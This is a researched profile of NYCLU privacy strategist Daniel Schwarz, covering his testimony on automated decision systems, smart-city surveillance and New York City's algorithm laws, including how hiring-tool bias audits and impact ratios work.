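# Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union: career, testimony and positions on algorithms and surveillance

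## His career, his role at the NYCLU and his record as a witness

Daniel Schwarz is a Senior Privacy and Technology Strategist at the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in New York State. He trained in computer science and in art. Since January 2020 he has testified for the NYCLU on software that helps agencies and employers make decisions about people, and on technology that tracks people through the city. He gave most of that testimony to the New York City Council's Committee on Technology.

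### From computer science and art to policy

Schwarz studied computer science and media at HdM Stuttgart, a media university in Germany, and at the Universidade Federal de Santa Catarina in Brazil. He held an artist residency at Fabrica in Italy from 2011 to 2012 and received an M.F.A. from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2015. The older of the NYCLU's two staff biographies of him gives the fuller account of these years.

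His art deals with much the same subject as his policy work. The older biography lists its themes as control and power structures, state authority, border politics and cartography, all in connection with surveillance. The places that have shown his work include the Municipal Art Gallery in Los Angeles, the Massachusetts Museum of Contemporary Art, the Nevada Museum of Art and the National Gallery of Canada. Neither this biography nor the current one gives his starting date at the NYCLU or his own account of the move into policy. The earliest known testimony under his name, *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (2020), dates from January 22 of that year, so he was working there by then. (Six of his written testimonies share that title. Only the dates tell them apart.)

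The NYCLU's older biography of Schwarz gave his focus as "Algorithmic Accountability and Smart City projects". The current one instead describes the aims of his work, which are to curtail surveillance in all its forms, advance digital equity and justice, and get protective laws and policies enacted. The articles beside the biography have also changed, from hiring algorithms and the city's public Wi-Fi kiosks to license plate readers.

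His title has also gained the word "Senior", probably after October 2024. *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz, Privacy and Technology Strategist* (2024), citymeetings.nyc's record of a hearing that month, doesn't include the word. The NYCLU's bylines don't show when the title changed, because the website uses "Senior" even on comments he wrote in 2022.

The new description probably doesn't mean he changed fields. He was already testifying to the Council on face recognition in February 2023 (Schwarz, 2023, *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*), when "smart city projects" would have been a poor summary of his work.

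### The organization he speaks for

The NYCLU is the New York affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union. Its executive director, Donna Lieberman, dated its work to 1951 in *Testimony*, given to the Council about protest at a Republican National Convention. In his testimonies, Schwarz said the NYCLU had eight offices and more than 180,000 members and supporters. That membership figure is the same in January 2020 and September 2024, so it is best treated as approximate.

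In its own fifty-year history, the NYCLU says it is best known for lawsuits but also lobbies legislators, educates the public and organizes in communities. In a footnote to the February 2023 testimony, Schwarz lists NYCLU lawsuits against the New York Police Department over its monitoring of political activists, its surveillance of Muslims, and its refusal to answer a records request about technology that might affect Black Lives Matter protests. He works in the Policy Department, and neither biography lists a law degree.

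The NYCLU was also working on algorithms before his name appeared on any known testimony. It sent open letters about the city's task force on automated decisions in January 2018, August 2018 and March 2019, and joined researchers and advocates in producing AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a report critical of the task force.

Schwarz testifies "on behalf of" the NYCLU, so the positions in his testimony are the organization's as well as his. Much of the wording is shared too. A passage arguing that speed and scale are worth having only if the underlying decisions are good appears almost unchanged in his testimonies of November 2020 and September 2024, and in the NYCLU's *Testimony of the New York Civil Liberties Union* (2023), which has no individual's name on its title page. Because shared text can't establish who wrote what, a testimony counts as his only if the document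 or the hearing record names him.

### How a hearing works

At a hearing, a committee of legislators takes testimony on a bill, an agency's work, or both. A bill in the City Council is called an "Intro.", and its name includes the year because each legislative session has its own numbering. Intro. 199-2024 is a bill for an office of algorithmic accountability that Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez sponsored in February 2024, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). An Intro. that passes becomes a Local Law and gets a new number. For example, Intro. 1696-2017 became Local Law 49 of 2018. State bills have an "A." number in the Assembly and an "S." number in the Senate.

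Members of the public wait a long time to testify. citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024) gives timings for a Council hearing on September 30, 2024, about MyCity, the city's online portal for public services. Gutiérrez, the chair, opened the hearing, and a colleague explained his bill. The city's chief technology officer began testifying about seven minutes in, and members questioned him and his staff until just past the two-hour mark. A state senator, advocacy groups, a taxi driver, a childcare association and others then spoke, mostly for about three minutes each, and some took questions.

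Schwarz was not among the speakers that day. Four weeks later, he spoke for about two minutes at a hearing on the use of AI by city agencies, starting two hours and seven minutes into the recording. He named the bills that the NYCLU opposed, listed what a good law would contain, recommended some models and referred the committee to "detailed recommendations in our written testimony". He gave no example of a system that had failed. The transcript on citymeetings.nyc has errors typical of speech recognition, such as "Boswell Impressive Technology Act" for the Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act, so it is more reliable for his positions than for his exact words.

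Schwarz presents his evidence in his written testimony. His statement to the State Assembly a month earlier has more than twenty footnotes and describes several cases, too many to explain in two minutes. In one, an Arkansas Medicaid program misjudged the care needs of patients with cerebral palsy or diabetes, and the flaw came to light only after long litigation had forced the disclosure of the program's code. But written testimony proves only that he submitted it. The October 2024 statement is the only one for which a record of him speaking confirms that he attended.

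State hearings can be harder to get into. The New York State Legislature's *Public Hearing Calendar* (2026) announced a Senate committee hearing on high-risk uses of AI six days ahead, with oral testimony "by invitation only". The New York State Senate's later report on the hearing (2026) groups the witnesses into six panels, including labor, industry, academia and advocates. A committee that picks its speakers can balance the panels, but it also decides who gets to speak. The MyCity hearing, by contrast, included a man who signed up as a member of the public.

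### The terms he relies on

The broadest term in the testimony is "automated decision system", or ADS. In January 2020 Schwarz used it for any software, system or process meant to "automate, aid, or replace" the decisions people make. The later testimonies use slightly different nouns and the same three verbs. "Aid" matters most because it covers programs that score people for an official to consider, which a law limited to fully automatic decisions would miss. Read literally, the definition also covers an ordinary spreadsheet, so a law built on it would need some further test of which systems deserve scrutiny.

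An impact assessment is a study of whether a system works, whom it may harm and how to reduce the harm. Schwarz (2024), in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, his September statement to the Assembly, took as a model the Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act (BOT Act), a state bill on hiring algorithms and workplace surveillance. The bill would require employers to examine

- whether a tool is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure;
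- whether it could have a disparate impact, which is a worse result for a legally protected group whether or not anyone intended it, and what could remedy that;
- how it affects accessibility for people with disabilities.

Schwarz (2021), in *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, asked that city agencies assess a technology before acquiring it and throughout its use, and that they publish the assessments.

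He also insists that the assessor be independent. In his November statement, *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, Schwarz (2020) argued that vendors have a financial incentive to test their own products, or hire a friendly firm, and report no bias.

A private right of action lets a harmed person sue without waiting for a government agency to act. In the same November testimony, Schwarz called it necessary for "actual accountability", saying the city's human rights commission lacked the capacity to enforce the law alone. His argument depends on that claim, but he gave no caseload or staffing figures to support it. He also asked that the law let people who win such cases recover their attorneys' fees and protect workers and applicants from retaliation. In *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (Schwarz, 2023), his June statement on the city's Wi-Fi kiosks, he asked for both private lawsuits and enforcement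 by regulators.

### The record of testimony

The table lists the testimonies to legislators that name him. Since it holds only confirmed cases, seven is a minimum.

| Date | Body | Subject | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 22, 2020 | City Council, Committee on Technology | ADS in city agencies | Schwarz gave qualified support to Intro. 1806-2019 |
| November 13, 2020 | City Council, Committee on Technology | Regulation of ADS, chiefly in hiring | Schwarz opposed Intro. 1894-2020 as drafted |
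| January 19, 2021 | City Council, Committee on Technology | "Smart city" technology | Schwarz asked for transparency, strict limits on data collection and bans on discriminatory technology |
| February 24, 2023 | City Council, Committee on Consumer and Worker Protection | Face recognition in businesses | Schwarz called Local Law 3 of 2021 insufficient and asked for opt-in consent |
| June 7, 2023 | City Council, Committee on Technology | LinkNYC kiosks | Schwarz asked for a full list of hardware, an independent software audit and a private right of action |
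| September 20, 2024 | State Assembly, Committees on Consumer Affairs and Protection and on Science and Technology | AI and consumer protection | Schwarz offered the Digital Fairness Act, a state privacy and ADS bill, and the BOT Act as models |
| October 28, 2024 | City Council, Committee on Technology | AI and ADS in city agencies | Schwarz opposed Intros. 199, 926 and 1024 as drafted, as citymeetings.nyc recorded |

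Only one of these, the Assembly testimony of September 2024, went to state legislators. It is a written statement, so it does not show that he spoke at the hearing, and no in-person appearance by him before a state committee is confirmed. The table omits three testimonies that carry only the NYCLU's name. The first, dated October 19, 2023, went to two Assembly committees and concerned AI and the workforce. The other two went to the City Council. *Testimony Before the New York City Council Committee on Technology* concerned the MyCity portal, and *Testimony on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance* supported Intros. 217 and 425. Schwarz may still have contributed to all three, since the summary of the NYCLU's written testimony on AI in city agencies also has no byline, and he spoke for the organization at that hearing.

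He has also sent comments to city agencies. These comments form a separate list because an agency writing rules can only decide how to carry out a law the Council has already passed.

- 2021: Schwarz, in *Testimony on Implementation of Local Law 3 of 2021*, asked for rules that would give the public basic information about the biometric tools businesses use. He later dated the NYCLU's testimony at the rule-making hearing to August 30, 2021.
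- 2022: Schwarz, in *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*, urged the responsible department to strengthen its proposed rules for Local Law 144 of 2021, the city's law on hiring software.

### Sensors in the street

The testimonies of January 2021 and June 2023 best match the "smart city projects" in the older biography. In 2021 Schwarz called "smart city" an umbrella term for urban surveillance technology. The term covers networked devices that collect and share data, and software that analyzes the data and makes or supports decisions. He was concerned that harmless-looking equipment can acquire new uses. A streetlight that adjusts its own brightness may also carry cameras and microphones, or a city can add them later. He pointed out that such streetlights in San Diego became a source of evidence against Black Lives Matter protesters.

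Each LinkNYC kiosk in New York City contains thirty sensors, and according to Schwarz the operators had never published a detailed list of them. Meanwhile Intersection, which sells the kiosks' advertising, was promising clients "hypertargeting in the physical world". Schwarz says that at a City Council hearing in May 2022, the chief operating officer of the city's technology office did not know that the kiosks had Bluetooth. Under questioning, the official disclosed that the office had just had an audit done.

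The office released that audit in January 2023, without an announcement and with heavy redactions. The accounting firm KPMG had found that the operator was not anonymizing the MAC addresses of people's devices, although its privacy policy said it would. A MAC address is a hardware identifier that a phone can give off while searching for a network, so a kiosk may pick it up from someone who is only walking past. Together, the finding and the sales material are good evidence that the kiosks could track people and that someone wanted to sell the results. The published audit did not establish how much tracking took place, which is why Schwarz asked the Council for the hardware list and an independent audit of the software.

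## Algorithms used by New York City agencies

New York City's first law on its own algorithms began as a bill introduced in August 2017 by James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's Committee on Technology. The bill would have made agencies publish the source code of programs they used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing. Vacca had been unable to answer constituents' questions about the results of such programs. In December the Council dropped the code requirement and created a task force instead, as the AI Now Institute recounted in its shadow report. The bill became Local Law 49 in January 2018.

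### A task force that examined no system

The task force had 18 months to recommend how the city should manage automated decision systems (ADS). Under Local Law 49, its recommendations had to cover how to decide which systems need oversight, explain a decision to the person affected, detect and correct unequal effects on protected groups, and inform the public. The task force had no power to audit, and the law did not require agencies to disclose proprietary information or anything that might compromise public safety or interfere with police work.

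The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) recommended in its November report that the city build its capacity to manage automated decision systems, broaden public discussion of them and formalize oversight of them. Two months later, Schwarz told the Council that the task force had not examined a single system, and that members from outside government had asked unsuccessfully to see specific ones. The task force did thank twelve city agencies and offices, including the Police Department, for insights or briefings, but a briefing from an agency is a much weaker check than examining the system itself.

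The shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes*, lists Schwarz and three NYCLU colleagues among its contributors, so he was at the organization by December 2019. The list doesn't show who wrote which parts. The contributors finished before the official report came out, so they reconstructed the history of the law and made their own recommendations, some for particular agencies. The criticism of the official report's contents comes from Schwarz's testimony.

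### The argument and its examples

Schwarz began that testimony with the reasons agencies give for using ADS: speed, lower cost, accuracy and neutrality. He accepted that software adds speed and scale, but he argued against the claims of accuracy and neutrality in three steps.

1. Secrecy hides design choices and errors. Developers treat their systems as proprietary, so outsiders can't review them, and software gets a reputation for objectivity that nobody has tested.
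2. Biased records produce biased outputs. A system that learns from past decisions will repeat whatever was wrong with them.
3. People can't contest a decision if they don't know that software shaped it. The agency knows about the system and the person affected does not, which widens an existing imbalance of power.

He concluded that the public needs to know which systems agencies use, whether anyone has studied their accuracy and effects, and how a harmed person can get redress. Without this information, he argued, people can't properly debate what role, if any, automated decision systems should have in government.

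His examples support some steps of his argument better than others. The Arkansas Medicaid program is an example of an error that secrecy prolonged. In New York City, he cites a DNA analysis tool that the chief medical examiner's office used. An independent review of its source code raised serious doubts about its validity, including whether someone had deliberately skewed the code to produce more matches. That points to an error or a hidden design choice that reviewers needed the code to see. Neither example shows that a system treated one racial group worse than another.

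Schwarz said that an automated decision system in Indiana blocked hundreds of thousands of people from support services and left them struggling to challenge the decisions. He called it a flawed machine-learning system but didn't explain how it worked or what the flaw was. The case is good evidence that automated errors can spread widely and that appeals can be hard. It is weaker evidence for the third step, that people are unaware of the software, because he did not show this was true of those affected in Indiana.

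Schwarz's clearest example of bias came from outside city government. Researchers found that a widely used health care algorithm failed to identify many Black patients, which made them less likely to get into treatment. For New York, he inferred that a program trained on the Police Department's stop-and-frisk records will reproduce the pattern of unconstitutional and racially biased stops they reflect. That reasoning is sound for any such program, but he didn't name a police system trained on those records. The secrecy he complained of would have made one hard to identify.

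Schwarz also objected to pretrial risk scores, on different grounds. These tools identify attributes shared by people who missed court dates, give each attribute a weight and add up a score for a new defendant. The city had rebuilt its tool in 2019 using cases from 2010 to 2014. Schwarz said such a score ignores whatever was particular to those years, "freezes a government judgment in the realities of the past", and takes away a defendant's ability to argue that he or she will come back to court.

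This objection would hold even if the score were accurate, unbiased and public, so more disclosure can't settle it. Schwarz praised the Criminal Justice Agency for putting the scoring of its risk assessment tool on its website, though he wanted it to publish the thresholds and underlying data too. If a judge treats the score as one piece of advice, the defendant can still make a case, so the complaint about lost agency is less convincing than if the score effectively decided the outcome.

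### Intro. 1806 and the exemption for public safety

In January 2020, Schwarz supported Intro. 1806-2019, a bill to require agencies to report every ADS they used, what each was meant to measure, what decisions it made, who developed it and how long it had been in use. He called the bill "a modest, but necessary first step" and wanted two changes.

Schwarz proposed two changes to the bill. The first would have excluded routine tools for cybersecurity and for backing up, keeping or deleting data. As drafted, the bill could have covered virus scanners and automatic software updates, and these trivial entries would have made the useful ones hard to find. The second change would have required detailed documentation and an analysis of racial equity for systems that affect people's lives and rights.

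Schwarz objected to the broad "public safety" exemptions in an executive order and a bill. Mayor Bill de Blasio signed the order, which created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, on the day of the task force report. The bill, Intro. 1447-2019, called for an annual inventory of agency data. Schwarz expected the police to read such exemptions as widely as possible. He thought they were backwards, since biased data does the most damage where a decision can take away someone's liberty or life.

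The Council passed an amended Intro. 1806 in December 2021, and it became law the next month without the mayor's signature. New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022) defines an "algorithmic tool" as one that uses machine learning, predictive analytics or similar methods to make or assist decisions that materially affect the public. It excludes calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets. This addresses Schwarz's concern about overbreadth, though in a different way. Because the definition depends on the method used, it could also exclude a crude scoring formula written by hand, however harmful.

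The law does not require the racial equity analysis he had asked for. It also bars agencies from disclosing anything that would "endanger the safety of the public", so the bill he supported came to include the kind of exemption he had criticized elsewhere. Nothing in the law attributes any of the changes to him or the NYCLU.

The number of tools agencies reported rose each year, from 31 in 2022 to 86 in 2025, according to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). In 2025, 58 agencies took part and 19 of them reported tools. Schwarz compiled his own list in 2020 from sources such as lawsuits, procurement data and public records requests. The table shows the latest counts for the agencies he named.

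| Agency | Uses Schwarz listed in 2020 | Tools reported for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | Teacher evaluation, student placement | 7 |
| Police | Predictive policing, gang database, Patternizr (which recommends related cases), license plate readers, social media monitoring, face recognition | 3 |
| Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice | Predicting failure to appear in court | 0 |
| Fire | Anticipating where fires may start | 5 |
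| Health | Identifying serious pregnancy complications | 17 |
| Administration for Children's Services | Child-welfare software | 6 |
| Human Resources Administration | Finding benefit fraud | 5, for its parent, the Department of Social Services |
| Housing Authority | Predicting malfunctions in buildings | 0 |
| Center for Innovation through Data Intelligence | Predicting family homelessness | No separate entry |

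The agencies' counts do not match Schwarz's list. Some tools, such as software that predicts broken boilers, may not affect anyone's rights enough to fall under Local Law 35, and agencies may have retired others. The difference is harder to interpret for the police department, which reported three tools, while Schwarz listed six technologies. Differing definitions might explain the gap, or the department might have relied on the safety clause. The law does not require agencies to disclose when they rely on that clause.

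### The bills of 2024

By October 2024 the New York City Council had shifted its focus from which algorithms agencies used to who should supervise them. Its *Int. No. 199* would have set up an "office of algorithmic data integrity". Intro. 926, from Council Member Julie Menin, dealt with standards for agencies' use of AI. Intro. 1024 called for a public list of the AI tools that the city had approved, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1024* (2024).

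Schwarz opposed all three bills as drafted. In the citymeetings.nyc transcript *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz*, he argued that they lacked definite requirements and covered too little, and he warned that they could entrench ineffective regulation. He wanted a law that covered ADS broadly and required impact assessments. Agencies would also have to notify the people affected and let them contest results and request disability accommodations. The transcript also appears to show him calling for a ban on tools that break the law, threaten people's welfare or discriminate.

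This was a stricter position than in 2020, when he backed a modest bill as a first step. He did not explain the difference in his two minutes of testimony. A likely reason is that a disclosure law leaves room for stronger rules later, while an office with vague duties can give the impression that the city has already dealt with the problem.

Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defense office, had similar concerns but took a different position on Intro. 199. In *Use of Automated Decision Systems & AI by NYC agencies*, Gosdigian (2024) supported the bill with caveats. She wanted strict data protection at the new office and objected to language that would let agencies withhold reports on public safety grounds. If the Council kept that language, she said, agencies should have to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption. She gave ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, as an example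 of a police technology that needed oversight, citing a city comptroller's audit that found its classifications accurate only 13% of the time.

Of the other two bills, she thought Intro. 926 lacked enough detail on the consequences for agencies that broke the rules, so she proposed private lawsuits or loss of permission to use the tool. Under Intro. 1024, she feared that an agency would use a tool on the approved list for a purpose that nobody had reviewed. She asked for written reasons for each approval, the specific purposes it covered and the tool's version number.

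The city administration objected to creating a new office. In citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024), a city official warned that the bill might unintentionally dismantle the risk assessment process the city was building under its AI Action Plan, along with the staffing for Local Law 35 reports. The office would also take over some investigations and enforcement from the Commission on Human Rights. Gutiérrez, the bill's sponsor, pressed officials on these objections, pointing out that the mayor had supported a similar state bill, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 199 and the proposed Office of Algorithmic Data* (2024).

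The worry about overlap was reasonable, but the existing arrangements had a weak record. Mayor Eric Adams's administration cut the algorithms officer's post in 2022 and gave its duties to the new Office of Technology and Innovation. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) reported that the office said it had "addressed" 35 of the AI Action Plan's 37 goals but did not make clear which ones it had finished.

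The Council passed amended versions of all three bills on November 25, 2025. The vote on Intro. 199 was 48 to 0. intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* lists Intros. 199, 926 and 1024 as Local Laws 188, 193 and 195. According to intro.nyc, Intro. 199 creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which must assess tools' risks before agencies deploy them, take public complaints and comments, and carry out corrective action. New York City Council (2025) described Intro. 926 as requiring basic compliance standards for AI that affects the public, and Intro. 1024 as requiring a list of the systems the office has assessed.

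Assessing tools before deployment and having a complaints process are both closer to what Schwarz wanted than only listing approved tools. The change from "approved" to "assessed" may also ease Gosdigian's concern about the list. But the Council's summaries include no individual notice or right to contest a particular decision. Neither the summaries nor City & State's coverage mentions Schwarz or the NYCLU, so there is no basis for crediting him with the amendments.

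Some critics still found the package too vague. At a Council meeting in October 2025, Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project said that it didn't specify standards for use or criteria for audits. Schwarz had made a similar complaint the year before. By contrast, John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer for the city, told City & State that he would watch whether reviews were fast enough for agencies and left room to test low-risk tools.

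Since then, McDonough (2026), in *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, has described calls on Mayor Zohran Mamdani both to expand the use of new technology and to restrain it. A month later, McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reported that the state comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on government use of AI.

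### The Digital Fairness Act and state law

The Digital Fairness Act, the state bill that Schwarz offered the City Council as a model, combines privacy rules with limits on government use of automated decision systems. In October 2024, the NYCLU listed it as A.3308 and S.2277. New York bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislative session, so the bill had to pass by the end of 2024 or be reintroduced.

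Governor Kathy Hochul signed a different bill into law, the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act), on December 21, 2024, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07543* (2023). It regulates how state agencies use automated decision-making and AI, so it doesn't cover the city agencies on Schwarz's list.

The definition added to state law in *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 401*, in the version due to take effect in December 2025, resembles Schwarz's. It covers software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, but it describes systems that produce their conclusions "without meaningful human discretion". An agency could argue that a score falls outside the definition if an official is free to ignore it. Schwarz's definition includes the word "aid", which leaves less room for that argument.

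### Illustration: safeguards for a child-welfare tool

The Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a risk model since May 2018 to choose investigations for extra review. The agency opens about 50,000 investigations a year and can review about 3,000 of them, or 6%. On day 10 of an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. Each case gets the score of its highest-risk child, and reviewers get the cases with the highest scores. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation says that reviewers and investigators do not receive the scores, and that the model is not used for any other decision about the family.

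The hypothetical example below shows what stronger rules would change by applying six safeguards to this model. Schwarz has asked for independent assessment, notice and a way to contest results. The example also includes a governing policy, a public hearing with a vote, and human review. ACS has not put the model through this process.

- A governing policy would fix what the score is for. ACS already describes a narrow use, and a binding policy would stop it from later using the same score to help decide whether to remove a child from home.
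- A public hearing and a vote would come before the first use. Parents and their lawyers could ask why the model predicts substantiated allegations, which depend partly on whom the agency investigates and what its staff conclude. If ACS watches some neighborhoods more closely, the model may learn that pattern as risk.
- A neutral auditor would test that possibility. City & State reported criticism of an ACS tool for using variables that correlate with income, such as neighborhood and family size. The auditor would compare errors across groups and also check the original test. ACS trained the model on 815,284 past observations and tested it on 205,241, but the city's entry gives no accuracy figure. For two other ACS models, the city says that no family appears in both sets. It doesn't say so for this one, and an overlap could make the model look more accurate than it is.
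- Notice would tell a family that a score had helped to select its case. This has a cost, because a parent could take the notice as an accusation when the purpose of the review is to check the agency's own work.
- A right to contest would let the family correct the records behind the score, such as an earlier investigation entered under the wrong name. A family can't disprove a forecast, so this right would mostly concern facts about the past.
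- Human review would mean that someone with access to the score could decide that the model had picked the wrong case. At present people review the investigation, and if they find gaps they raise them with the field office. Since they never see the score, they are in no position to question it.

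## Software that screens job applicants

Intro. 1894-2020 was a New York City bill to regulate software that screens job applicants. Schwarz agreed that such software needed regulation, but in November 2020 he opposed the bill as drafted. He told the Committee on Technology that the bill would "give cover to vendors" of discriminatory systems and could increase the use of harmful ones. The Council passed an amended version on November 10, 2021. It became Local Law 144 without the signature of Mayor Bill de Blasio, who said he supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Targets Artificial Intelligence Bias in Hiring Under New Law* (2021).

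### From the bill to the law

Schwarz had five main objections. The bill covered only the sale of hiring tools, so an employer could keep using one it already had or build its own, as Amazon had done with a tool that turned out to be sexist. The bill's definition of these tools left out many that don't rely on statistical methods such as machine learning, and it covered picking out preferred candidates but not rejecting or rating people. The bill did not say who would conduct the audits, so vendors could choose the auditors. Applicants would learn which qualifications a tool had assessed, but Schwarz doubted that this would help them recognize discrimination. The bill also gave applicants no right to sue.

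The table sets these objections against the enacted text, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021).

| Objection in 2020 | Local Law 144 as enacted | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers sale, not use | Employers and employment agencies may not use a tool without an audit from the past year | Met |
| Narrow definition | Covers scores, classifications and recommendations in hiring and promotion, but only from listed techniques and only if they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Partly met |
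| Vendors choose auditors | Requires an independent auditor but sets no process for choosing one | Partly met |
| Weak notice | Requires notice ten business days before use and lets candidates request an alternative process, but still describes only the qualifications and characteristics assessed | Partly met |
| No right to sue | Keeps any existing right to sue but creates no new one | Not met |

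The change from regulating the sale of these tools to regulating their use closed the largest gap, because employers now also need an audit for tools they already owned or had built themselves. Applicants who could already sue for discrimination still can, but the city's lawyers enforce the new duties. The law doesn't include the attorneys' fees or the protection from retaliation that Schwarz wanted. Penalties are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

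### How a bias audit works

A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Under the final rules that New York City adopted in 2023, auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

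The "four-fifths rule", a common benchmark in US employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 must publish it in a summary of the audit before using the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law doesn't require employers to act on the result. Other discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

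One of the worked examples in the rules concerns software that scores applicants for "culture fit". Among Asian women, 25% score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, for a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and, as far as Local Law 144 is concerned, keep using the software. (The example has only 12 Asian women and 16 Hispanic men, so a real audit of that size would prove little.)

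The ratio is unstable for small groups. In another example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise the ratio to about 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still give the group's numbers and explain why the ratio was left out.

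### His comments on the draft rules

DCWP published its first draft of the rules in September 2022. In his comments that October, Schwarz objected to the draft's interpretation of "substantially assist". If an employer used several criteria, the draft covered a tool only when its output counted for more than any other criterion. Schwarz pointed out that an employer could avoid the law by using two tools and giving them equal weight. The final rules kept the draft's wording. They also cover an employer who relies on one output alone or uses it to overrule other conclusions, but neither provision applies to Schwarz's example.

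Schwarz wanted a much broader audit. Auditors would examine the training data, look for proxies for protected traits, consider less discriminatory alternatives and check that the tool measured abilities the job required. They would also consider age and disability. The published results would name the vendor, the product version and the auditor. The final rules require none of this. They also kept a sentence saying that employers need not provide an alternative selection process, which in his view reduced the right to request one to "an empty protection".

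DCWP did make two changes Schwarz had asked for. In October he asked it to state plainly in the rules that continued use of a tool requires an audit every year. DCWP added this to the second draft in December, and Schwarz dropped the request when he resubmitted his comments in January 2023. In those comments he still complained that the rules had no cutoff for very small groups, and DCWP added the 2% exclusion to the final version. But DCWP also heard from employers, law firms, software developers and other advocates, and it did not say whose comments had led to which change.

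### What an audit can miss

In 2023, Schwarz and Simon McCormack, a senior writer at the NYCLU, argued in *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired* that an audit can find a tool free of bias even if the tool discriminates. They also wrote that the city had not heeded the NYCLU's calls to change the rules. The city had not made the major changes, but it had made the two smaller ones.

Their best evidence concerns missing data. One audit based its race figures on 10 million job applications, only about a fifth of the total, because the applicant's race was unknown in almost 40 million others. DCWP does not let auditors infer the missing information. That avoids bad guesses, but the published ratio will be misleading if people who leave the question blank fare differently from those who answer it.

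The article also points out that employers use the same tool differently. If a resume screener scores applicants from one to ten, one employer may interview everyone who scores above five and another only those who score at least nine. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 47 of 100 women score above the median, but only 20 of the men and 8 of the women score at least nine. The audit formula for scores uses the median, so the audit would report a ratio of women's rate to men's of about 0.9. At the employer that requires a nine, the same ratio for interviews would be 0.4.

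Pooling data can also hide differences. Employers may rely on an audit that combines data from several companies, even if those companies used the tool to fill different types of jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) likewise criticizes the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between a single ratio for all positions and a separate ratio for each position.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, shows that overall hiring figures can conceal disparities at earlier stages. Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a statistically significant disparity. But in shortlisting, the gender ratios were 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs.

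McCormack and Schwarz also object that the audits don't test whether a tool works. Vendors may claim to measure traits such as "grit" from a video interview, which McCormack and Schwarz say research does not support. This problem is separate from bias, since a tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless for hiring. People in the auditing business have also criticized the audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list impact ratios and data reliability among the challenges they met while building software for these audits.

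### Compliance and enforcement

In September 2024, Schwarz told the State Assembly that more than a year of experience had shown Local Law 144 to be "far too weak". The source he cited was his own article with McCormack, so his verdict needs independent support.

Few employers have published audits. Researchers counted only 19 in the first six months after enforcement began in July 2023, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study in which 5% of 391 covered employers had posted audit reports. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.80. Most of the tools may have had little disparate impact, or employers with bad results may not have published them. Outsiders can't easily tell, because an employer can also decide that its tool doesn't influence its decisions enough to fall under the law.

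The published audits are also narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls them "disparate impact" audits because they measure only that type of bias, and only by race and gender. A 2025 analysis of 116 public audits, also cited in *Applied and Filtered*, called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

The strongest evidence on enforcement comes from the office of State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli. In December 2025 it published an audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025, a period given in DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives the main figures:

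- DCWP reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.
- DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools in two years.
- The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, and operators routed only three correctly.

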